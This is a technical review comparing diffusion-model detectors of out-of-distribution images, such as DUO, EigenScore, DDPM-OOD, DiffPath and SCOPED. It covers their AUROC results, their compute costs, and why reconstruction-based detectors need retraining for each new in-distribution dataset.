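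On real images, *EigenScore* compares the two quantities using the same noise levels and number of noise samples. Its score averaged an AUROC of 0.834 over 12 dataset pairs, against 0.652 for MSE. The largest eigenvalue alone reached 0.840, so most of the useful information seems to lie in a single direction.

The method's main strength is near-OOD detection. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 was 0.880, against 0.618 for DDPM-OOD. But it did worse than DDPM-OOD on all three pairs with SVHN as the OOD data, for example 0.661 against 0.870 when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. House numbers may be so plain that the denoiser's uncertainty in restoring them is low, even though it was trained on other images.

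### Comparing two denoised versions of one image

GEPC measures whether the denoiser treats an image consistently when the image is rotated. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the same group had introduced in February 2026.

The detector adds noise to the test image and makes flipped or rotated copies of the noisy version. It denoises all of them, undoes the flips and rotations, and measures how much the results disagree. Held-out ID images show how much disagreement is normal at each noise level. Disagreement should be greater for OOD images, because the network wasn't trained to treat them consistently.

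This expectation is less obvious for some ID datasets, since an upside-down face is unfamiliar to a network trained on upright faces. GEPC nevertheless averaged 0.945 with CelebA as ID data in Javid and colleagues' tests. It also scored 0.935 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, the best of all 13 detectors, while DDPM-OOD scored only 0.642. It was weak at near-OOD detection, scoring 0.582 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and 0.427 on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10.

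### Combining error with sensitivity

DUO adds a second measurement to the one-step pixel MSE. Like *EigenScore*, it nudges the noisy image, but it measures the response in the features of one of the network's internal layers instead of in the final output.

DUO nudges the noisy image forwards and backwards along 32 random directions, records how the features change, and sums the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these changes. The sum is large if the features respond strongly to the nudges. Doing this at three noise levels takes 32 × 2 × 3 = 192 evaluations, which leaves five of the 197 for the reconstruction error.

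An internal layer can be more informative than the output because later layers may cancel the response. Javid and colleagues tested models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at t = 100. Sensitivity was higher for SVHN images than for ID images in the most responsive internal layers, but about the same or lower at the output. This may be why DUO reaches 0.986 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, while *EigenScore*'s method, which uses the output, reaches 0.810.

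Sensitivity can also reveal differences that the feature values don't. In an example by Javid and colleagues, ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the feature equals the input x. OOD inputs are spread evenly between 2 and 2.5, and the feature equals 2(x − 2). Both sets of feature values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they can't be used to tell ID from OOD inputs. But the feature changes twice as fast for OOD inputs, so its sensitivity separates the two groups perfectly.

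The builder has to choose a layer, the noise levels and the weight of each measurement without seeing OOD images. To choose the layer, DUO uses rotated and upside-down copies of held-out ID images as substitutes for OOD images and picks the layer that separates them best from the originals. It then picks the noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among ID images, relative to its mean. A rule based on ID data alone sets the weight γ in the final score:

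S = γ · (standardised error) + (1 − γ) · (standardised sensitivity)

Suppose the OOD images have a mean error Δ_R standard deviations above the ID mean, and a mean sensitivity Δ_J standard deviations above it. If the two measurements have correlation ρ on ID images, the combined score separates the means by

d = (γΔ_R + (1 − γ)Δ_J) / √(γ² + (1 − γ)² + 2γ(1 − γ)ρ)

standard deviations. If Δ_R = Δ_J = 1 and the measurements are uncorrelated, equal weights give d = √2. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, the AUROC rises from 0.76 for either measurement alone to 0.84 for both.

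A reconstruction error that is reversed, meaning lower on OOD images, can still improve detection when combined with sensitivity. If Δ_R = −0.3, Δ_J = 1 and ρ = −0.6, the best weight for the error is about 0.27, and the AUROC rises slightly, from 0.76 with sensitivity alone to about 0.77. The error shifts the OOD mean the wrong way, but it also cancels some of the random variation in sensitivity. Javid and colleagues observed this on a real pair with a reversed error. Across 14 pairs, the formula predicted the measured AUROC to within about 0.037 on average.

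### Accuracy and cost

The table below lists five detectors from Javid and colleagues' comparison, with their average AUROC over the 12 pairs and the time each takes to score one image on an A100 GPU. All five use a diffusion model trained on the ID data.

| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC | Evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | One-step MSE and internal sensitivity | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |
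| *EigenScore* | Variance of possible clean images | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | MSE and LPIPS after full denoising | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
| GEPC | Consistency under flips and rotations | 0.784 | 16 | 0.15 |
| LMD | LPIPS after filling in gaps | 0.771 | 10,000 | 190.85 |

DUO is the most accurate on average and about 34 times faster than *EigenScore*'s method. GEPC is even faster but much less accurate. LMD takes over three minutes per image because it runs ten complete denoising chains of 1,000 steps each. This is too slow for most uses unless a faster sampler works equally well.

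DUO's lead is large on detailed images. With 256×256-pixel faces as ID data, it averaged 0.999 against animal faces and microscope images, compared with 0.826 for GEPC. With ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels, it averaged 0.882 against house numbers and textures, compared with 0.732 for *EigenScore*'s method.

However, DUO does not solve the problem of varied ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it scored 0.657 against CIFAR-10, 0.544 against CelebA and 0.839 against SVHN. DDPM-OOD scored higher against SVHN, at 0.870.

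DUO also scored 1.000 on all three pairs with CelebA as ID data, and resizing may have contributed to this. In the same comparison, DiffPath scored 1.000 on CelebA vs CIFAR-10. Heng and colleagues measured a similar score for DiffPath before they corrected for unequal resizing, and a far lower one afterwards. Without the CelebA pairs, DUO averages 0.862 over the other nine, *EigenScore*'s method 0.807 and DDPM-OOD 0.774. The ranking and the size of DUO's lead are almost unchanged, so neither depends on the CelebA results.

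### How much depends on the network

Published comparisons often use different diffusion models for different detectors, so a better score could come from a better network. Rouzoumka and colleagues controlled for this by giving every detector the same networks, noise levels and test images. They trained improved-diffusion and EDM networks separately on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as ID data and tested each against the other two as well as CIFAR-100 and a set of textures, making 12 pairs. The results in each column of the table come from one network used for all 12 pairs.

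| Detector | Improved-diffusion, CIFAR-10 | EDM, CIFAR-10 | Improved-diffusion, CelebA | EDM, CelebA | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 | 1 |
| MSMA | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 10 |
| DiffPath | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 | 10 |
| GEPC | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 | 8 |
| DDPM-OOD, MSE only | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 | 364 |

CFS, the group's own detector, compares a few of the network's internal features for a test image with those for ID images. MSMA records the size of the estimated noise at several levels.

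The DDPM-OOD row greatly understates the original method's performance. The version in this test uses pixel MSE without LPIPS, and on eight of the 12 pairs the network was not trained on the ID data. Reconstruction error relies on the network pulling OOD images towards the ID images, and a network that was not trained on the ID data can't be expected to do this. The other detectors also do somewhat worse under these conditions, but CFS and MSMA only need the network's responses to differ between the two datasets.

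Even without DDPM-OOD, the best and worst detectors in each column differ by 0.14 to 0.27. Changing the network shifts a detector's average by at most 0.041 for CFS, 0.053 for DiffPath, 0.091 for MSMA and 0.158 for GEPC. The choice of score therefore usually matters more than the choice of network, although changing the network can shift an average by more than the 0.059 difference between DUO and *EigenScore*'s method.

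Neither of those two detectors was part of this test. Rouzoumka and colleagues left out *EigenScore*'s method because it required a lot of computation and did not work reliably with some of the public networks. The best evidence that *EigenScore*'s score is better than reconstruction error is still the paper's own comparison with MSE, where the gap was 0.182. DUO's lead would be more convincing if someone repeated the comparison with several networks for each ID dataset.

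## Why a new in-distribution dataset requires a new model

A reconstruction detector stores its definition of normal in the denoiser's weights. The network reconstructs noisy images to look like the kind it was trained on, and calibration adds only a few numbers, such as the usual error at each noise level and a threshold. A hospital that has a detector for chest X-rays and wants one for hand X-rays therefore has to change the weights, which usually means training another network. Heng and colleagues make the same point about detectors based on generative models in general, and mention that it matters in continual learning, where the ID data change over time.

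### The error gap for a model trained on other data

The earlier split of the error gap into difficulty and mismatch assumed a model of the ID data. Now suppose that the model learned from some other distribution m, and call its denoiser h. As before, f and g are the ideal denoisers for the ID and OOD images. The same algebra works for both sets of images:

x − h(xₜ) = (x − f(xₜ)) + (f(xₜ) − h(xₜ)) for ID images

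x − h(xₜ) = (x − g(xₜ)) + (g(xₜ) − h(xₜ)) for OOD images

Squaring and averaging removes the cross terms, for the same reason as before, and subtracting the ID error from the OOD error gives

OOD error − ID error = (OOD difficulty − ID difficulty) + (mismatch of OOD data with m − mismatch of ID data with m)

The mismatch of a dataset with m is the average squared distance between h and that dataset's ideal denoiser, measured on noisy images from the dataset. This formula directly extends the proof by Javid and colleagues and is not a published theorem. They state the result for a model of the ID data, but the step that splits the OOD error holds for any denoiser.

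If m is the ID distribution, h equals f and the ID mismatch is zero, so the second bracket cannot be negative. With any other m, the ID mismatch is nonzero and the bracket can have either sign. It is always negative if the OOD images come from m.

A figure in *EigenScore* shows how two models denoised the same noisy CelebA faces. The model trained on CelebA returned sharp faces, and the one trained on CIFAR-100 returned blurrier ones. If faces became the new in-distribution data and the builder kept the CIFAR-100 model, this blur would raise the reconstruction error of images that the detector should accept.

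By the identity on which *EigenScore* relies, adding up the mismatch over all noise levels, with suitable weights, gives a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026), which credits the identity to Verdú, derives it from a more general result about cross-entropy. Applied to the extended formula, it turns the second bracket into

KL(OOD ‖ m) − KL(ID ‖ m)

Across all noise levels combined, the mismatch therefore helps detection only if the OOD data are farther than the ID data from the model's training data.

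### The one-dimensional example with a different model

In the earlier example, each image is a single number, and signal and noise have equal weight. A model trained on numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), gives an image x the score x²/4 + 1/4. The table shows the average error of three models on two sets of images.

| Model trained on | Error on N(0, 1) images | Error on N(3, 1) images |
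|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| N(3, 1) | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| N(0, 100) | 0.9804 | 0.9813 |

Suppose the ID data change from N(0, 1) to N(3, 1), but the detector still uses the model trained on N(0, 1). The new ID images have an average reconstruction error of 2.75, and the detector flags most of them. The old images, which are now OOD, still average 0.5. Both sets are equally difficult to denoise, so the entire OOD-minus-ID gap of −2.25 comes from the mismatch between the model's training data and the new ID data. The AUROC is about 0.03. Training a model on N(3, 1) swaps the two average errors and raises the AUROC to about 0.97.

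Training on much broader data doesn't solve the problem. The N(0, 100) model is trained on numbers mostly between about −20 and 20, so it moves an input only 1% of the way towards 0 and removes almost none of the noise. An image at x = 0 scores 0.980 and one at x = 3 scores 0.981. The model has a mismatch of about 0.48 with both sets of images, and the two mismatches almost cancel.

The remaining difference is too small to use. With one noise sample, the score of a single image has a standard deviation of about 1.39. The builder would have to average about 2.5 million samples to reduce this random error to the size of the difference. An image with 3,072 such values, all shifted by 3, would still need about 800 samples. The N(0, 1) model needs only a handful of samples to separate x = 0 from x = 3, even for a single number.

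### Retraining and recalibration

Recalibrating means measuring held-out images from the new ID data and resetting the means, standard deviations and threshold. It takes much less compute than retraining and can fix the false-alarm rate under any model, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will still catch OOD images.

With the N(0, 1) model, a threshold of 1.21 accepts 95% of the original ID images but flags 85% of the new ones from N(3, 1). Raising the threshold to 5.64 lowers the false-alarm rate on the new images to 5%, but the detector then accepts everything between about −4.6 and 4.6, which includes practically all the old images.

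The builder could instead flag both unusually low and unusually high scores. With 2.5% of the new ID images beyond each limit, this would catch about 70% of the old images. It could not catch an image at −3, however, because that image has the same score as one at 3. Calibration only applies a rule to the score, so it cannot separate the two. Retraining on N(3, 1) changes the score to (x − 3)²/4 + 1/4, which is 9.25 at −3 and 0.25 at 3.

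DDPM-OOD records 200 distances for each image and averages them into a single number. Averaging loses information, because two images with the same average may still differ in the individual distances. Detectors that avoid retraining depend on measurements that keep these differences.

A retrained model also needs calibration, and some detectors need a lot of it. For example, DUO's internal layer must be selected again for each ID dataset. Javid and colleagues report that the selected layer had 16×16 feature maps for both CIFAR datasets and 8×8 maps for SVHN and CelebA. Selecting the layer does not change the network's weights.

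### Tests with a model trained on other data

In their flood experiments, Le Bellier and Audebert trained one model on pre-flood images of Germany and another on pre-flood images of Louisiana, then ran each on the other region. The table gives AUROCs for ODEED, their detector that uses no random noise, with the distance that suited each task.

| Task | Distance | Region's own model | Other region's model |
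|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, before vs after the flood | LPIPS | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| Germany, before vs after the flood | LPIPS | 0.879 | 0.840 |
| Louisiana, dry vs flooded areas | MSE | 0.869 | 0.760 |
| Germany, dry vs flooded areas | MSE | 0.836 | 0.700 |

Errors rose on both ID and OOD images when the model came from the other region, so the old threshold no longer worked. In the before-and-after tests, the images kept their ranking, and recalibrating the threshold would have been enough. In the tests on flooded areas, however, the AUROC fell by 0.11 and 0.14, and with LPIPS it fell from 0.753 to 0.458 in the German test. The researchers call the differences in performance slight and consider this promising for data that change over time, which is too generous for the flooded-area results. Over all 16 combinations of task, region, detector and distance, the average AUROC fell from 0.714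 to 0.666.

The two regions are also a favourable case for reusing a model. Both sets of images come from the same satellite company and show roads, roofs and fields from above, so a model of one region fits the other fairly well.

A model that transfers this well may fail to detect a change of region. ODEED had AUROCs of only 0.412 to 0.683 at telling one region from the other, and Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that the model generalises well enough to reconstruct both. One-step denoising with MSE scored 0.863 with Germany as ID data but 0.335 with Louisiana. The images of Louisiana tended to have larger errors whichever region the model was trained on, so the difficulty of the images seems to have affected the errors more than whether they came from the training region.

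Pixel error on ordinary photographs gives a rougher comparison. The MSE version of DDPM-OOD averaged 0.550 to 0.581 when Rouzoumka and colleagues used one network for all 12 dataset pairs. One-step MSE averaged 0.652 in *EigenScore*, which used a separate network for each ID dataset. The dataset pairs and denoising procedures also differ, so the gap of 0.07 to 0.10 is only a loose estimate of the benefit of training the network on the ID dataset.

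*How Does Diffusion Influence Pretrained Language Models on Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) tracks how the gap between ID and OOD reconstruction error develops during training, using text instead of images. The researchers trained a separate diffusion model on each of four ID datasets, starting from the pretrained language model RoBERTa. One comparison used questions from TREC-10 as ID data and image captions from Multi30K as OOD data. At a high noise level, t = 700, the error on ID text fell during training and then levelled off, while the model became much worse at restoring OOD text. Longer training on the ID data therefore helped create the difference in error that a detector needs. Image networks may behave differently, since they keep a general ability to restore outlines and smooth regions.

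Training on the ID data doesn't guarantee a usable gap in reconstruction error. Yang and colleagues plotted the pixel errors of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the distributions for CIFAR-10 and OOD images almost coincided. Training on the ID data removes the ID mismatch, but the OOD mismatch can still be small, and the OOD images can still be easier to reconstruct.

### How many models researchers train, and the cost

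Graham and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models for one paper. Four were for natural images and clothing. The other 12 were for MedNIST, which has six classes that each needed one model at 64×64 pixels and another at 128×128.

In *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2023) adapted DDPM-OOD for a competition on brain MRI and abdominal CT scans. They trained two identical networks separately, one for each part of the body, and used nearly the same procedure for both, so the two detectors differed mainly in their weights.

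| Study | ID data | Models | Training per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA, SVHN | 4 | 300 epochs |
| Graham and colleagues | Six MedNIST classes at two sizes | 12 | 300 epochs |
| Huijben and colleagues | Brain MRI, abdominal CT | 2 | 60 epochs |
| Le Bellier and Audebert | Germany, Louisiana | 2 | 40,000 steps, about 48 hours |

A MedNIST class has 10,000 images, so 300 epochs show the network at most 3 million images. A training step takes roughly three times as much compute as a plain evaluation, because the network also has to compute gradients. Training therefore takes about as much compute as 9 million evaluations. The full version of DDPM-OOD uses 5,050 evaluations per test image, so scoring about 1,800 images takes as much compute as training. With the 343-evaluation version, it takes about 26,000 images to match training.

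For a hospital that scores thousands of scans with the full version, one more training run adds relatively little computation. Training takes up a larger share for a builder who has many small ID datasets or uses a detector that needs only a few evaluations per image. Training is also slower on large images. The satellite models processed about as many images during training as a MedNIST model, 3.2 million, but training took two days at 256×256 pixels.

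### When ID images are scarce

A network trained on a small ID dataset can memorise its training images, and more computing time can't solve this problem. The networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues did this when trained on 100 faces or fewer. A network that has memorised its training images models only those images rather than the ID distribution. In the extended formula, m is then the training set itself, so new ID images don't match it, and neither do OOD images.

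Calibrating on held-out images would reveal the larger ID errors and raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more OOD images. It would also leave fewer images for training. If a builder with 1,000 ID images reserved 500 for calibration, as Javid and colleagues did, only 500 would be left to train the network.

Most of the published detectors were trained on thousands of images. The German part of the flood dataset has 5,864 pairs of images. Le Bellier and Audebert also tested an existing model, trained on 8,000 cloud-free satellite images, as a cloud detector. Its AUROC was 0.851 with MSE, compared with 0.883 for average brightness alone. However, the diffusion model wrongly accepted fewer cloudy images at a threshold that kept 95% of the clear ones.

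Huijben and colleagues trained on 90% each of 800 brain scans and 550 abdominal scans. They cut the scans into two-dimensional slices, which gave up to about 184,000 training images of brains and 127,000 of abdomens. Slices from the same scan are very similar, so the data is less varied than the number of images suggests.

Slicing also prevents the network from using the relation between neighbouring slices. The detector easily found blurred scans and scans with uneven brightness, but it did poorly when the researchers stretched a scan out of shape, swapped two patches or blacked out a slice. Huijben and colleagues conclude that their model lacked anatomical awareness, and they recommend models that process more than one slice at a time. An organ-specific model can evidently restore the organ's texture without learning its anatomy.

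### OOD images in the training set

Unlabelled training sets can contain images that the builder would not want to accept, such as a few diseased scans among the healthy ones. If a share c of the training images are of some OOD kind, the model's density for such an image is at least c times the density that a perfect model of that kind would give. It follows that

KL(OOD ‖ m) ≤ log₂(1/c) bits

For c = 1%, the limit is 6.6 bits per image, summed over all noise levels. Without contamination, the divergence is about 19,900 bits for an image with 3,072 independent values that each follow N(0, 1) in the ID data and N(3, 1) in the OOD data. One contaminating image in a hundred would therefore remove nearly all the mismatch, and the errors would then differ mainly because of difficulty.

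This limit holds for an ideal denoiser, and the effect is probably smaller in real networks. In a training set of 10,000 images, 1% is only 100, and the face networks memorised their data when trained on about that many. A network that has memorised 100 diseased scans may still restore a new one badly. The risk grows with the number of contaminating images and their similarity to each other, and it mainly affects detection of images like them.

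OOD images in the calibration set do a different sort of damage by raising the detection threshold. Suppose 1% of the held-out images are OOD and have the highest scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile then flags about 4% of true ID images instead of 5%, which is harmless. If 6% are OOD, the threshold falls among their scores, and the detector accepts some OOD images as ID even though every OOD image scores higher than every ID image.

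### Several categories and changing ID data

One model can learn several categories if all of them count as normal. CIFAR-10, for example, contains ten kinds of object, and a detector trained on it should accept them all. It is a problem, however, if a model trained on several categories has to accept one of them and reject the others.

The limit for contaminated data also applies here. If a model is trained on equal numbers of images from six categories, an ideal denoiser's total mismatch with each category is at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A MedNIST model trained on all six classes could therefore hardly use mismatch to tell a hand X-ray from a head CT, however carefully the builder calibrated it on hands. It could still recognise an image from outside all six classes.

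Factory inspection is a milder case, because undamaged screws and undamaged bottles are both normal and only damaged ones should be flagged. The formula allows a shared model here, but a more varied training set gives the network more material for reproducing a defect. Under Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory, a denoiser could reproduce a scratch on a bottle using the edge of a screw thread.

The alternative is to keep one model per category. If the category of an image is known, for example because the scanner records the body part, the detector needs to run only the matching model. If not, it can run every model and accept the image if any of them does. With six models, this takes six times as much compute as running one and makes the detector more likely to accept an OOD image. If each model wrongly accepted 2% of OOD images, independently of the others, the detector would accept about 11%.

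Separate models are easier to update when the ID data change. The builder adds a category by training one new model and removes a category by deleting its model. Adding a category to a pooled model means training on the old and new images together, so the builder must have kept the old ones. Training only on the new images risks making the model worse at reconstructing the old categories, as in the one-dimensional example, where the N(3, 1) model gives the old images an average error of 2.75. Removing a category is even harder, because the network has to unlearn it.

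When ID images change gradually, as satellite images do with the seasons, a new threshold may be enough for a while. The builder can measure the current model's error on recent ID images. If the error has risen, the images have become harder to denoise or less like the training data. Recalibrating the threshold will then restore the false-alarm rate, but the builder needs OOD images to measure how much worse detection has become.

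### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning, or continuing to train an existing network on new data, could reduce the training needed to add a new ID dataset. *Exploiting Diffusion Prior for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator, using ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes as ID data. The training runs for 10 epochs and reduces the MSE between each image and its reconstruction. The weights still change for the ID dataset, but training starts from Stable Diffusion's existing weights.

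Minimizing the training loss makes the network better at restoring ID images, which reduces the ID mismatch. The loss is computed without OOD images, so it does nothing directly to make them harder to restore. In that study, the OOD images were textures, plants, places and natural scenes outside the 1,000 classes. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of web images and has almost certainly seen many like them. If it still restores them well after fine-tuning, the OOD mismatch is small too. A reconstruction detector therefore benefits when fine-tuning makes the network forget old abilities, which engineers usually try to prevent.

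The experiments on text suggest that broad pretraining need not prevent this. RoBERTa learned from more diverse text than BERT, an older language model, and by itself copes better with OOD text. After diffusion training on the ID data, however, the gap between OOD and ID error was larger with RoBERTa than with BERT, according to *How Does Diffusion Influence Pretrained Language Models on Out-of-Distribution Data?*

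Newer detectors still need training on ID data. Javid and colleagues call DUO "training-free" because it trains nothing beyond the diffusion model. They list its dependence on an ID-trained model as a limitation when ID data are scarce or training is expensive. They propose applying DUO to large general-purpose diffusion models, with only light calibration or adaptation to the ID data. With calibration alone, DUO's reconstruction error would have the same problem as the N(0, 100) model, so this version would probably have to rely mainly on the sensitivity of the network's internal features.

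## Detectors that use one diffusion model for many datasets

A detector can avoid retraining for each dataset if it uses the ID data only for calibration, not to train the network. Reconstruction error is poorly suited to this because it relies on the network making images look more like the ID data. In 2024, Heng and colleagues proposed DiffPath, which measures how a fixed network responds to ID images and flags images that produce an unusual response.

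### How DiffPath scores an image

DiffPath uses an existing diffusion model, such as one trained on ImageNet photographs, without changing its weights. It scores an image in five steps.

1. Start from the clean image and move it towards pure noise in ten steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and a fixed formula uses the estimate to compute the image at the next noise level. The detector adds no random noise, so an image always follows the same path.
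2. Record the estimated noise ε̂ at each step, and its rate of change from one step to the next.
3. Reduce these records to six numbers. For both ε̂ and its rate of change, add up the values, their squares and their cubes over all pixels and steps.
4. Do the same for the ID training images, and fit a probability density to their sets of six numbers. Heng and colleagues use a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions.
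5. Look up the density at the test image's six numbers. The lower the density, the more likely the image is to be OOD.

For a new ID dataset, the builder repeats only step 4. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this takes 500,000 evaluations. Training a new network on the same images for 300 epochs would take as much compute as about 45 million evaluations.

DiffPath flags images whose measurements are rare among ID images, whether large or small, while a reconstruction detector flags only images with large errors. In the earlier example, each of an image's 3,072 values has variance 1 in the ID data and 0.25 in the OOD data. Practically every OOD image then has a smaller reconstruction error than the ID images, so a reconstruction detector would miss it. With an ideal model of the ID data, the squares of ε̂ would add up to about a quarter of their usual total, almost 30 standard deviations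 below the ID mean, so DiffPath would flag the image.

The one-dimensional example shows how the same approach lets a detector reuse a model. The table gives the noise that two ideal models estimate along the noise-free path, at the level where signal and noise have equal weight.

| Model trained on | Image at −3 | Image at 0 | Image at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | −2.12 | 0 | 2.12 |
| N(0, 100) | −0.030 | 0 | 0.030 |

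Suppose the new ID data follow N(3, 1). With either the N(0, 1) or the N(0, 100) model, a density fitted to the estimates for these data peaks at the value for x = 3. The AUROC against N(0, 1) images is about 0.97, the same as after retraining the denoiser. The detector also flags an image at −3, even though it has the same reconstruction error as one at 3 under the N(0, 1) model. The N(0, 100) model was useless for reconstruction because random noise hid a tiny difference in error. Here its estimates are about 70 times smaller than the N(0, 1) model's, but no random noise hides them.

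Reducing a real image's thousands of values to six numbers discards most of the information. Heng and colleagues also tested a simpler version that keeps only one number, the total squared rate of change. This version could not distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their negatives (0.500), because squaring removes the sign, while the version with six numbers scored 0.994.

DiffPath's theory rests on a version of the KL identity that *EigenScore* also uses. This identity requires an ideal model of each of the two datasets being compared, but DiffPath uses a single model that may fit neither. The case for using one model is empirical. It maps images from unfamiliar datasets to roughly pure noise, and its estimates along the way differ between datasets.

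### The choice of base model

Heng and colleagues tested five versions of the base model, including one with random weights. They tested each of three ID datasets against four OOD datasets: CIFAR-100, a set of textures, and the other two ID datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for each ID dataset.

| Base model trained on | CIFAR-10 as ID | SVHN as ID | CelebA as ID | All 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
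| CelebA | 0.830 | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.724 | 0.969 | 0.866 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet | 0.695 | 0.958 | 0.899 | 0.850 |
| SVHN | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.853 | 0.838 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.403 | 0.605 | 0.495 | 0.501 |

The random network performs at chance, so DiffPath depends on what the model has learned. The CelebA model comes close to MSMA, which averaged 0.945 in the same tests with a separate model for each ID dataset. Both methods use ten evaluations per image.

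However, six of the 12 pairs include CelebA as ID or OOD data. On the other six, the CelebA model averages 0.883 and the ImageNet model 0.857, so most of the CelebA model's lead comes from tests on the kind of image it was trained on. The ImageNet model's 0.850 is a better guide for someone building a detector for images that are all new to the model. The comparison is also inexact because the ImageNet model works at 64×64 pixels and the others at 32×32.

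The ImageNet model failed most clearly on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where it scored 0.502. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN models scored 0.484 and 0.482, and only the CelebA model separated the two datasets well, with 0.897. Training on the ID data still helps in most cases. The SVHN and CelebA models were the best for their own datasets, and the CIFAR-10 model was the best at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN and CIFAR-100.

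No base model solved near-OOD detection. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, all four trained models scored between 0.579 and 0.604. With TinyImageNet as ID data, the ImageNet model averaged 0.845 against two sets of similar photographs, higher than four classifier-based detectors (0.787 to 0.818). But TinyImageNet consists of ImageNet pictures, so the base model had been trained on the ID data.

### DiffPathV2

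Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*, keep DiffPath's six-number design but compute the numbers from the squared difference between the estimated and true noise at each pixel. Their detector, DiffPathV2, sums each of the first three powers of this error, and of its rate of change, over pixels and noise levels. It gives more weight to pixels where the image and the accumulated noise estimates differ in structure, as measured by SSIM.

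At any given noise level, this error is proportional to the one-step reconstruction error. DiffPathV2 therefore returns to reconstruction error, but it fits a density to several summaries of the error instead of assuming that a larger error means an image is OOD. The paper argues that OOD images should produce larger errors. That isn't guaranteed, but the detector only requires the errors of the two datasets to differ.

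"Zero-shot" in the title means that DiffPathV2 doesn't retrain the diffusion model for the ID dataset. It still needs ID images, because it fits a Gaussian mixture to their measurements.

### SCOPED

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, replace the path with measurements at two separate noise levels. Let p be the density of noisy images that the model has learned, and let u = −∇log p, which a diffusion model provides directly. SCOPED computes

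T = ‖u‖² / κ

where κ is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix ∂u/∂x. For images drawn from p, the numerator and denominator have the same average, so T should be close to 1. For example, if p is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² in each of d values, then u = x/σ² and κ = d/σ², so T = ‖x‖²/(dσ²). With 3,072 values, T rarely differs from 1 by more than a few percent.

Images from another dataset can have a different typical T. Under a model of N(0, 1), images whose values follow N(3, 1) have T ≈ 10 when the noise is very weak. SCOPED therefore fits a density to the T values of ID images and flags images whose T is improbable under that density. Like the one-number DiffPath, it can fail to tell two datasets apart, since images whose values follow N(−3, 1) also have T ≈ 10.

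Computing all of ∂u/∂x would take a lot of computation, so SCOPED multiplies it by a random vector v and takes the dot product of the result with v. On average, this gives κ, and it takes about as much computation as one more evaluation. The detector does this at t = 1 and t = 300, levels chosen from ID images alone, and keeps whichever result more strongly suggests that the image is OOD. This takes about four evaluations in total, which can run in parallel, while DiffPath's ten must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before.

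Barkley and colleagues tested SCOPED on nine of DiffPath's 12 pairs, using the same CelebA network. SCOPED averaged 0.892 and DiffPath 0.918. According to Barkley and colleagues, DiffPath's settings were tuned on the OOD benchmarks, which would give it an unfair advantage. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, SCOPED scored only 0.477. A version that used the best single noise level for each pair scored 0.768 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and averaged 0.944 overall, but finding that level requires OOD images.

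The paper says the base model is trained once on a diverse dataset, although for images this dataset contains only faces. Its experiments with simulated robots suggest that more varied training data does not always improve detection, since for two of three robots, a model trained on the most varied recordings was a worse detector than models trained on more uniform ones.

### All three detectors in the 2026 comparison

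Javid and colleagues included these detectors in their comparison of 13 methods. Their 12 pairs differ from DiffPath's because they used CIFAR-100 as a fourth ID dataset and left out the textures. The table also gives averages over the nine pairs common to both sets of tests.

| Detector | Diffusion model trained on | Nine shared pairs | All 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | Each ID dataset | 0.969 | 0.897 |
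| DDPM-OOD | Each ID dataset | 0.886 | 0.817 |
| DiffPathV2 | CelebA | 0.889 | 0.810 |
| DiffPath | CelebA | 0.813 | 0.784 |
| SCOPED | Not stated | 0.803 | 0.756 |

On the shared pairs, DiffPath's average score fell from 0.918 in the original tests to 0.813. The two tests used different networks, both trained on CelebA. More than two thirds of the drop comes from SVHN vs CelebA, where the score fell from 0.979 to 0.328.

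A fitted density can rate OOD images as more typical than ID images if the OOD measurements cluster where ID measurements are most common. For example, if a measurement averages 0 for both kinds of image, with a standard deviation of 1 for ID images and 0.5 for OOD images, the AUROC is about 0.30. Something similar may have happened with SVHN vs CelebA, although the published scores aren't enough to confirm it.

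DiffPathV2 scored 0.883 on that pair, which accounts for its whole lead over DiffPath. Over the other 11 pairs, DiffPath averaged 0.825 and DiffPathV2 0.803. Abdi's group reported a notable improvement on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, but here DiffPathV2 scored 0.535 and DiffPath 0.554.

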